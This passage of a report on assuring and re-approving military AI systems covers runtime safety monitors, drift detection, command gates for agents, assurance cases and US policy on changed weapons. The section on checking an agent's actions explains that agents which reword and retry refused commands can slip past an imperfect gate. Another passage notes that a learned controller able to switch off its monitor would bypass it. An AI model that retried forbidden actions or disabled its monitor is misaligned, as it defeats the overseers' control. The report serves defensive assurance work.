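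The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so changes to the aircraft can invalidate it. If a heavier load cuts the pull-up acceleration in the example from 20 to 15 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 333 metres of height during the manoeuvre. It would hit the ground if it started the pull-up at 300 metres, a height the monitor still classifies as safe. In this example, engineers would need a new proof after fitting different fuel tanks, but not after updating the AI.

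A monitor can also fail along with the controller if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write that existing designs tend to intervene too often and can, in principle, still allow violations. Hobbs and colleagues themselves present runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the controller, not a replacement for it.

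### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this method to fighter aircraft. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. When that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and, in the F-16, pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

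In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's designers put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, which came third, because they feared that pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough to make pilots do so. To find out when a recovery counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before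 the last possible moment. Before the system was fielded, the test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019. By 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

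These counts depend on judging whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder when the pilot pulled up after a warning. According to EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, the Air Force Safety Center credits a related system on the F-22 with three saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them. Counts of saves also leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain, but this figure describes the system's capability rather than its results in real emergencies.

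A version that also prevents mid-air collisions did well in flight tests in 2017. As of 2021, it was not in service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions. A monitor can use a map to avoid terrain, but to avoid another aircraft it needs that aircraft's current position.

Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. If a learned controller replaced the pilot, engineers would have to prevent it from doing either, since both would bypass the monitor.

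### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and be flown by experimental software. In the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, it became the first real fighter flown by AI agents in mock combat. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) states that the algorithms went from computer-simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years.

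Kohler (2024) reports in an Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight, but these figures don't show how many different versions flew.

AFRL reports that engineers could switch algorithms on the X-62A in minutes and fly updated AI agents again within hours, which an official attributed to the design of the "safety trip system". Several protections made this possible. A safety pilot is always aboard and can disengage the AI. The aircraft also disengages the test system itself if it detects unsafe commands, and the original flight-control computer stays in place, according to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*. Engineers trained the agents in simulation, and in the 12 flights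 of December 2022 the agents fought only simulated opponents and had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

Dogfights against a piloted F-16 followed in 2023, beginning with defensive manoeuvres. The two aircraft eventually flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler writes that the safety pilots did not have to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

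By themselves, 21 flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 13 percent per flight. The case for flying the next version depended on the protections, which stayed the same while the software changed. These protections protected the aircraft but provided no assurance that the AI would win a fight or choose the right opponent.

Later flights have moved closer to real combat. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (February 2026) relays a report that AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile. In April 2026 the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The announcement does not give the number of attempts. Earlier tests had typically fed the AI simulated sensor data,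 according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of flights that tested stricter safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users had set. By July the Air Force had also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other modified F-16s (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

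### What a simple rule cannot check

Auto GCAS works because a map and a few equations are enough to establish whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground. There is no comparable rule for whether a truck is a lawful target, which depends on who is inside, whether they are surrendering and how much harm an attack would do to people nearby. A monitor that checked this would need its own recogniser, which would be as hard to predict as the one it was checking.

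Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies even to a perfect recogniser. Suppose two situations call for opposite decisions, such as a truck full of soldiers and a truck full of furniture. Let β be the monitor's chance of blocking the permitted action, α its chance of admitting the forbidden one, and δ a measure of how much the sensor data differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

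α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the trucks look identical, a monitor that allows 90 percent of attacks on trucks carrying soldiers must also allow at least 90 percent of attacks on trucks carrying furniture. If δ is 0.3, it must still allow at least 60 percent. Only better information, such as data from a sensor that detects what a truck is carrying, can lower this minimum.

A force can instead limit where, when and against what a weapon may act. Kuntz recommends confining some systems to a stated area and time, and the British policy requires similar limits. Time and position are easy to check, at least while navigation works. A shorter permitted time makes mistakes less likely because the weapon's recogniser classifies fewer objects, even though it is no more accurate. Suppose a recogniser mislabels one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a tank, independently each time, and three civilian vehicles an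 hour pass through the permitted area. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 7 percent over 24 hours and 0.3 percent over one hour.

These limits depend on someone's forecast of who will be in the area. If a column of refugees enters it during the permitted hour, the limits on time and position will not prevent an attack. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues note that a system may have to leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground, so designers must decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

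Limits on target class are less dependable, because a limit such as "tanks only" relies on the label that the monitor was supposed to check. These limits work better when a separate measurement defines the class, such as the path of an incoming ballistic missile. The criteria must also exclude everything outside the class. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the aircraft met the system's measurable criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

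### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor may detect that an image is unlike the training data even if it cannot check whether the model's label is right. One common method measures how far the numbers the model computes just before assigning a label are from those for typical training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set threshold. Other monitors track the model's confidence or the disagreement between several models.

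The trade-off in setting the threshold depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a monitor flags 95 percent of unfamiliar images and 5 percent of familiar ones at one threshold, and 60 percent and 0.1 percent at a higher one. The table shows the results for 100,000 images.

| Unfamiliar images | Threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
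|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Low | 95 | 4,995 | 5 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | High | 60 | 100 | 40 | 38% |
| 4 in 10 | Low | 38,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 93% |

When unfamiliar images are rare, 49 out of 50 alarms at the low threshold are false, and operators will soon ignore the alarms. In a battle full of smoke, where unfamiliar images are common, most alarms at the same threshold are correct. The high threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses 40 of the 100 unfamiliar images.

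The recogniser may also label an unfamiliar image correctly, or mislabel a familiar one without triggering the alarm. Each update changes the recogniser's internal numbers, so testers have to set the alarm threshold again. Auto GCAS would need no such adjustment if a different pilot or AI took the controls.

### Detecting a gradual change

Drift is harder to detect because each image may look normal on its own. A drift monitor compares recent results with those from a reference period. Suppose the monitor above flags 5 percent of vehicles in normal conditions, and a second monitor counts the flags in each batch of 100 vehicles and raises an alarm at 12 or more.

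| Share of vehicles flagged | Chance of an alarm per batch | Average number of vehicles before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.4% | 23,400 |
| 7% | 4.7% | 2,100 |
| 10% | 30% | 340 |

If one vehicle passes each minute, a rise to 10 percent takes almost six hours to detect, and a rise to 7 percent takes about 35 hours. Lowering the alarm level would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

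Adding up small excesses works better for slow changes. After batch *t*, with *nₜ* flagged vehicles, the monitor calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + nₜ − 6)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 10. In normal conditions the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 7 percent it grows by about one per batch, so the alarm comes after roughly ten batches instead of 21, without more false alarms. That is still about 17 hours, during which the recogniser keeps labelling vehicles. These figures also assume that the vehicles are independent. A convoy of forty identical trucks could set off the alarm by itself.

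For an agent, the monitor can track how many sources it opens per task, which tools it uses or how often officers reject its recommendations. Operators can also give the agent the same practice tasks every week, using a copy of its current memory, and compare the results with those from the day it was approved. This might reveal that the agent maintaining the shipping picture has stopped investigating a vessel that it had only guessed was a trawler. A change in these statistics is not enough to identify its cause. For example, an agent may open more reports because the enemy has attacked. People therefore have to investigate, and they may decide that the system needs a new approval.

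### Checking an agent's actions

An agent acts by sending commands to software tools, so engineers can put a gate between the agent and the tools to check each command against written rules. These rules specify which databases the agent may read, which it may change, how many requests it may send and which commands need an officer's approval. Richard and colleagues count such "executable runtime constraints" among the few claims about agents that testers could support if the methods mature.

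A gate that sometimes makes mistakes is weaker than its error rate suggests, because agents normally rephrase a refused request and try again, even without malicious intent. Wan and colleagues calculate that if the gate wrongly admits 5 percent of forbidden actions, an agent that tries ten of them has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. With fifty tries, the chance is 92 percent. These figures assume that the gate's mistakes are independent. If the gate makes the same decision every time, retrying doesn't raise the risk above 5 percent. In the worst case, ten tries raise it to 50 percent.

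Designers can prevent an agent from getting past a limit by retrying if they fix the whole set of permitted actions in advance, using information the agent cannot influence, instead of judging each attempt separately. If a list permits only three databases, a request for a fourth fails on the fiftieth attempt just as it did on the first. If a second language model judges each request instead, a reworded request may succeed.

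Like the automated checks on plans, written rules can reject invalid commands but mostly cannot filter out valid but unwise ones. A series of permitted commands can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

### When the backup stops the mission

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds. Other backups end the flight, which *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls "terminal" recovery. If a reconnaissance drone's backup is to fly home, any false alarm ends its mission. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent per minute, the drone will abandon about 45 percent of its hour-long missions. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it will abandon about 6 percent.

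Commanders who keep losing missions will want to loosen the limit or disable the monitor, and an enemy who learns what triggers the backup can try to set it off. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting delays, false alarms and completed tasks along with safety margins, because a system that often stops unnecessarily has not resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness.

Some systems have no safe way to stop. A missile defence system that holds fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain spares friendly aircraft but may let a missile through to a city. Runtime assurance cannot resolve this trade-off, because its proof requires at least one acceptable action in every state it is meant to cover.

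### Can a person be the backup?

A person can judge things that no simple rule covers, such as whether a convoy looks like a field hospital. The X-62A's safety pilots show that human backup can work under good conditions. They were test pilots, each had one aircraft to watch, and the aircraft could also disengage the AI by itself. An officer who supervises dozens of recommendations and is prone to automation bias has none of these advantages.

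Even an expert may run out of time. An aircraft flying at 1,200 miles an hour covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. In the Arizona dive, the instructor saw the danger and called out in time, but he could not reach the controls.

The safety of human supervision depends heavily on what the system does when the supervising officer doesn't respond. If a weapon fires unless the officer objects, a distracted officer lets every mistake through. Requiring approval before firing means that distraction only causes a delay, which is safe unless waiting is itself dangerous. This is closer to runtime assurance, but the system can act no faster than the officer can approve.

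## Assurance cases and renewed approval after a change

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptable for a particular use. For example, an official who has to approve a recogniser may have results from four stages of testing, a monitor with a known false-alarm rate and a rule that an officer confirms every label. None of these alone establishes that the recogniser is acceptable for its intended use.

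Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Suppose the claim is that a recogniser rarely labels civilian vehicles as tanks, and the evidence is that it made no such mistake on 299 test pictures. That result supports the claim only if the test pictures are enough like the ones the recogniser will receive in service, so the argument must include reasons to believe they are.

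### A case for the vehicle recogniser

In this invented example, an army wants to use version A of its recogniser in one river valley from June to August. Analysts will see the labels and have at least a minute to check each one before anyone chooses a weapon. The main claim is that version A is acceptable for this use, and five narrower claims support it. The last column of the table shows the state of each link after the army replaces version A with version B.

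| Claim | Evidence | Argument | After version B replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In every listed condition, fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles get a military label | No such mistake in 299 pictures per condition | The pictures come from the same camera, in this valley, this summer | Broken. The results describe A, though testers can reuse the pictures |
| 2. Labels appear within half a second, on the right vehicle | 200 flights with the real drone and data link | The army will use the same drone and link | Partly holds. The link is the same, but B may run more slowly |
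| 3. Analysts catch at least 80 percent of wrong labels | A trial with twelve analysts and planted mistakes | The planted mistakes resemble A's own | Doubtful. B may make different mistakes |
| 4. No labels appear outside the valley or after August | Tests of a separate gate that checks position and date | The model cannot bypass the gate | Holds |
| 5. A monitor warns of unfamiliar images | Trials with pictures from another region | The alarm threshold suits A's internal numbers | Broken. Testers must set the threshold again |

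All the evidence is still true after the update, but some of it no longer supports a claim about the system in service. The army has to run B on the pictures, time it on the drone, reset the monitor and repeat at least part of the trial with analysts. It does not have to repeat all 200 flights or the tests of the gate.

The case also makes it harder to overlook a change of use. If someone connects the labels directly to a weapon, the analysts in claim 3 can no longer catch mistakes. The army would then need a new main claim, and probably a much stricter version of claim 1.

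Even if all five claims are true, they may not establish the main one. For example, none of them concerns friendly tanks, which matters if both sides drive the same model of tank. The step from the narrower claims to the main claim is also an argument, and someone has to check it for gaps.

### Which claims can testers support for an agent?

Richard and colleagues applied this approach to agents in military command. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, which described each practice in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They sorted the eight assumptions behind these practices into four groups. For three of the groups, they derived ten narrower claims that testers would have to support if the assumptions no longer held.

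| Group | Assumptions behind established tests | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | Testers can bound its behaviour; they can specify its inputs; its connections are fixed | 1. People trust the agent only for a limited role and context. 2. Testers can recognise a bad plan from its steps, even if the final answer looks acceptable. 3. Rules check high-consequence actions before the agent carries them out |
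| Stability | Its behaviour is repeatable; old results stay current; its objective is fixed | 4. Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation. 5. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted. 6. Corrections reach everything that depends on the corrected information in time |
| Combining parts | Results about the parts apply to the whole | 7. Testers have established confidence in the whole assembly again. 8. They can observe and describe what agents send one another. 9. They can trace failures to their origin and describe how errors spread. 10. They can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge in the assembly |
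| Supervision | An operator can control the system | None |

They derived no claims about supervision because such claims would need experiments with people, which their review did not cover. These experiments also depend on the claims about stability, because an officer can learn how far to trust an agent only if the agent's performance has a known baseline.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. Narrower claims could be supported, but only if the methods mature. They name four candidates: limiting the mission, judging plans by their steps, enforcing rules during operation, and measuring the range of variation between runs.

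The condition about methods is demanding. Experts need a long time to read every step of an agent's work, so developers often have a language model judge it instead. Richard and colleagues cite the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, in which none performed well on every type of task. In other studies, rewording the scoring instructions changed the judges' verdicts, and altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting failures than to certifying a system.

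Developers of self-driving cars declare the road types, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then sample tests from that range. It is much harder to limit a planning agent's role by declaring such a range, because an enemy is trying to change the situation the agent has to plan for.

Richard and colleagues regard the inference from test results to behaviour in the field as the weak step. An agent may have different memory, sources and connections by the time an officer relies on it, so testers may have stated a sensible claim and recorded every result correctly but have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in service. An official who sees only that the tests are complete may miss this problem.

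They also write that agents weaken the argument of an assurance case, not its claims or evidence. But their own account of unreliable judges suggests that agents weaken the evidence too. If nobody can reliably say whether a plan was good, the evidence is weak even before anyone tries to apply it to the field.

The review also relies on public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so it may miss classified programmes that have solved some of these problems. Official documents also describe formal procedures more fully than what experienced testers do on a range. About a dozen expert interviews helped fill that gap, but the researchers chose the participants through personal relationships. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred how agents strain the eight assumptions by comparing agents' properties with the test methods. The review is therefore good evidence about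 where an assurance case could fail, but it does not measure how often one would.

### A framework for building and maintaining a case

An assurance case needs people to write it, review it and keep it current. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Most of them work in the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In their procedure, the main claim to be supported for any system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.

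They want a single case because the department's reviewers work separately and can each miss a danger that spans more than one reviewer's area. In their example, a security team looks for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither examines whether manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. A shared case would also let reviewers use one another's test results instead of asking developers to repeat similar tests.

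The procedure has three phases:

1. Prepare. Developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They write the claims, decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it, and plan how to maintain assurance after fielding.
2. Establish. They run assessments, fix the problems they find and check the repairs. They then submit the case for review and acceptance.
3. Maintain. They monitor the fielded system, collect operators' reports, control which versions are in use and investigate incidents. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

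Before version A of the recogniser entered service, the army would have to decide how to handle version B. This requirement is the framework's most useful contribution to managing updates, because people can set the rules before they have a new version they are eager to install.

However, the framework does not define a major change, set acceptable error rates or prescribe test methods. Each programme and its organisation make these choices, so two programmes could follow the same framework and treat the same update differently. Kapusta and colleagues list retraining as a common modification that the maintenance plan may have to cover. They also acknowledge that programmes need more detail to apply the framework, and report no trial of it on a real system.

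### Sorting updates and counting new mistakes

A programme can sort updates by the claims they affect. For the recogniser, a new camera reopens claims 1, 2 and 5, and a new screen layout mainly reopens claim 3. A retrained model reopens every claim that depends on its outputs.

Teams of agents need a stricter rule. Richard and colleagues cite a proposal to reopen the assurance case for the whole system whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes, even if the new agent is already certified on its own. Testers can check how the new team handles errors by putting a false statement into one agent's message and seeing whether the others repeat, question or correct it.

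Sorting updates fails when people have to know an update's effects before they are allowed to test for them. A memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, comes close to requiring this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids a redundant review when two services buy the same jammer. But if the change is a retrained model, testers may have to examine it to know whether it creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version followed in November.

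Once testers know which claims to re-examine, they can run a regression test, which repeats old cases to check that an update has not broken anything. For a learned component, they should count negative flips separately for each kind of mistake. Suppose version B corrects 60 of version A's mistakes on 3,000 old pictures and makes 30 new ones:

| Kind of mistake | A's mistakes that B corrects | New mistakes by B |
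|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle labelled as civilian | 40 | 15 |
| Military vehicle given the wrong military label | 20 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicle given a military label | 0 | 5 |

B's score is one percentage point higher, but it has made five new mistakes of the kind most likely to kill civilians. If A and B were equally prone to this mistake, each case where only one of them made it would be equally likely to be A's or B's. The chance that all five would be B's is then (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent. The army has good reason to reject B, or at least to test it on many more civilian vehicles. It should set a limit for each kind of mistake before seeing the results, because afterwards someone may argue that five mistakes in 3,000 are not many.

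Testers also need to add recent pictures each time, while keeping enough old ones to check that earlier repairs still work.

### Trying the new version in service

An army can get recent pictures by running version B alongside version A. Both receive the same live images, but analysts see only A's labels, so B's mistakes cannot affect an attack. If the two versions processed 10,000 vehicles a day and labelled 2 percent of them differently, experts would have 200 pictures a day to examine, all from the conditions in which the army is fighting.

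This works well for a recogniser, because its labels do not change which images arrive next. An agent is harder to test this way. If it wants a patrol to inspect a ship but has no authority to request one, nobody learns what the patrol would have found or how the agent would have used the answer. Operators also never see B's labels during the trial, so they cannot learn its weaknesses from them.

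The next step is a staged release, in which a few units get the new version first. Suppose B has a new fault that causes a mistake on one vehicle in 10,000 on average, and 100 units each see 1,000 vehicles a day. If they all install B at once, they will make about ten mistakes on the first day. If only two units install it, they will see 30,000 vehicles in 15 days. They will make about three mistakes on average in that time, with a 95 percent chance of making at least one. A staged release only helps if someone notices the mistakes and the two units face conditions like everyone else's.

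If the fault is serious, the army can roll back to version A. This is easy for a recogniser that still has A installed, although A's test results may be out of date by then. It is harder for an agent that has already sent conclusions to other agents. Richard and colleagues note that restoring an earlier state also discards whatever the agent has correctly learned since. Other methods are meant to find and repair only the conclusions that depended on the error, but officers may act on a false report before every copy of it has been corrected, and a strike cannot be undone.

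An agent with memory can change without an update, so operators need something to compare it with. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the agent and its memory as approved, and periodically giving it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. In the shipping example, the copy might still flag a slow vessel for investigation when the fielded agent has recorded it as a trawler. The difference gives the officer of the watch a reason to check the record, although the fielded agent may be right if a patrol has inspected the vessel since the copy was made.

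To find out why the two differ, testers can change items in the agent's memory one at a time and see which ones affect its behaviour. This requires a record of where each item came from, and few operators keep one. A frozen copy does not help with a recogniser whose weights have not changed, because the copy would give the same labels.

Evidence can also have an expiry date. The recogniser's approval might lapse at the end of August, or earlier if the army changes the camera or a drift monitor raises an alarm. If the enemy usually changes its camouflage every two months, a six-month approval is too long. The approval should state what happens if nobody renews it. Switching the recogniser off during a battle could be dangerous, so the army might instead require a second analyst to check every label until testers finish retesting it. Richard and colleagues recommend assigning an owner to each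 uncertainty that testing cannot resolve, so that someone is responsible for acting when the approval expires.

### Approving changes in advance

If an army updates its recogniser every month, it may not have time for a full approval of each update. A change plan lets officials approve a limited range of future updates together. The best-developed example comes from American medicine.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness before the manufacturer makes it. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" for advance approval. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and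 an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can make the planned changes without a new application.

A plan for software that detects eye disease in photographs might allow retraining on pictures from more types of camera, as long as the new version still finds at least 90 percent of cases in a separate test set. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would need a new application.

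An army could write a similar plan for its recogniser. The plan might permit retraining on new pictures of the vehicle types already approved, but not new target types, a new camera or a direct connection to a weapon. It would set the highest acceptable rate for each kind of mistake and name the people who hold the test pictures. The army would still have to test every version, but officials would not have to keep a commander waiting each month while they renegotiated the rules.

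Some of the conditions that make such plans work in medicine are missing in war. Eye diseases do not change their appearance to avoid detection, so an old set of photographs can remain a fair test for years. An army would need new pictures for each update, and the enemy can influence what they show. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with another examination, while an army may never learn what was in a truck it destroyed. A hospital can openly tell its staff what the software was tested for, but an army that published its plan would reveal to the enemy which conditions it had not tested.

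A plan also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose it allows the error rate to rise by up to 0.2 percentage points with each update. After twelve updates, the error rate could have risen by 2.4 points even though every update passed. Testers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the version officials first approved as well as with its predecessor.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

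The main American policy on changes to autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. Such weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

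Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review. So are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so a recogniser that only supplies labels to analysts would probably fall outside it.

A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review at both points if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is expected to face. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A retrained model might fall outside an approval that covered one fixed model, but inside one that allowed monthly retraining within stated limits. The second kind of approval would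 work much like a change plan.

The directive requires the armed services to test any changes, including smaller ones, made after a weapon's initial operational test. They must also monitor whether changes to its design or surroundings call for more tests. This monitoring matters when the enemy adapts but the weapon stays the same, because the rule on new senior reviews applies only to modified versions. The operational testing office, whose staff Hegseth cut by about half in 2025, is responsible for the standards for these tests.

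The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, has summarised the directive as requiring new testing if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, although the clause on modified weapons does not mention learning in service. On that reading, a weapon that learned after every flight would need new testing each time. A more practical way to comply is to collect data in service, retrain the model elsewhere and test the result as a new version.

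A weapon's category can also change without a new model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack. Removing that step would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review when a modification does this, unless an exception applies. But a force that tracks only software versions might not notice that it had made such a modification.

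The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to June 5, so the update was due by September 3. The department does not appear to have published one by then or in the following weeks, so the 2023 text is still the latest confirmed public version.

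The same memorandum orders national security agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would address suppliers changing remotely hosted models without telling their customers, but the requirement does not specify how much testing should come before approval. The memorandum also calls for rapid access to the most advanced models, so agencies will have to approve such changes often.

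### Legal review of a changed weapon

Testing can establish how often a weapon makes a mistake, but lawyers have to assess whether international law permits its use. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to make this assessment for new weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's General Counsel coordinates the legal review of weapons submitted for senior approval.

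Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (2006) says that a state should review an approved weapon again if someone modifies it. This clearly applies to a new warhead, but less clearly to a retrained recogniser, because the weapon looks the same and has the same purpose. However, retraining can change how often the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and this rate partly determines whether a force can direct the weapon at military targets, which lawyers have to assess.

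Reviewing every monthly update from the beginning would take lawyers away from more difficult questions. They could instead record the facts their conclusion depends on, such as an error rate below 1 in 100 for civilian vehicles and no use in towns. An update would need only a short check if those facts still held, and a new review if they didn't or if nobody had measured them. Legal approval of the weapon would still not make any particular attack lawful, because the commander has to judge who is near the target at the time.

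The counter-drone memo sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, counted from when the lawyers receive the information they need, ExecutiveGov reports. Ten days may be enough to read a well-organised assurance case for a net that catches small drones, but the target will not help if the case lacks test results for the version under review.

### When the case becomes paperwork

Critics of assurance cases worry that people write them to justify decisions they have already made. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that a team asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends first trying to show that the system is unsafe.

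In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He found that they had treated the case as a paperwork exercise and left about 40 percent of the listed hazards open. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

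He criticises that safety case but defends the method. The method required people to list the hazards, and the list showed that many were unresolved, but nobody with the authority to stop the process acted on it. There is little experimental evidence on whether systems with assurance cases are safer than systems approved in other ways, so the defence rests mostly on examples and the reasoning behind the method.

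Kapusta and colleagues' framework allows the same failure. Developers set the criteria that others will use to express their confidence in the system, and they repeat the second phase until someone accepts the case. The procedure has no step for abandoning a system that cannot meet its claims. A programme manager could also reuse version A's case for version B by changing the name and updating a few numbers. The document would look complete even if nobody had asked whether the old arguments still applied.

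One remedy is to have people outside the project look for flaws in the assurance case. These reviewers need access to the system and its test data, and they must be able to report directly to the official who decides on approval. An organisation can check the reviewers by occasionally giving them a case with a planted gap, such as a test report for the wrong version. If they miss it, their approval of other cases deserves less trust.

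Another remedy is to record doubts in the case. Safety engineers call these "defeaters", because each would defeat part of the argument if true. For claim 1 about the recogniser, a reviewer might write that all the pictures of buses came from two dry days. The team could resolve this doubt by testing on rainy days, or restrict the recogniser to dry weather. It could also leave the doubt open and ask the official to accept it explicitly until a stated date. The number of resolved doubts does not measure how safe the system is, because one open doubt may matter more than twenty resolved ones, and the most serious doubt may not be on the list.

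These remedies work only if reviewers feel able to refuse approval. Under the counter-drone memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and delays that are not resolved quickly also go to higher levels. This discourages officials from blocking a useful weapon without a good reason. But if an approval needs no comparable explanation, a reviewer with doubts will find it easier to approve than to reject. The department could correct the imbalance by requiring officials who approve a system to sign a list of the doubts they have accepted.

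## How much evidence is enough, and who should decide

Even a careful assurance case leaves some doubts, and someone has to decide whether to accept them, wait for more evidence or refuse approval. Officials, researchers and lawyers disagree about which to do, largely because they disagree about how much harm delay does and how often people will catch a system's mistakes.

### Delay as a military risk

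Hegseth makes the fullest official argument for speed in the Department of War's memorandum of January 2026. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. He argues that the force that learns fastest will win, and that it learns by giving operators new systems and collecting their feedback within days. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

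He orders his staff to measure how fast they deploy systems, how much people use those systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. The memorandum does not require error rates, though a thorough measure of mission effect would include them.

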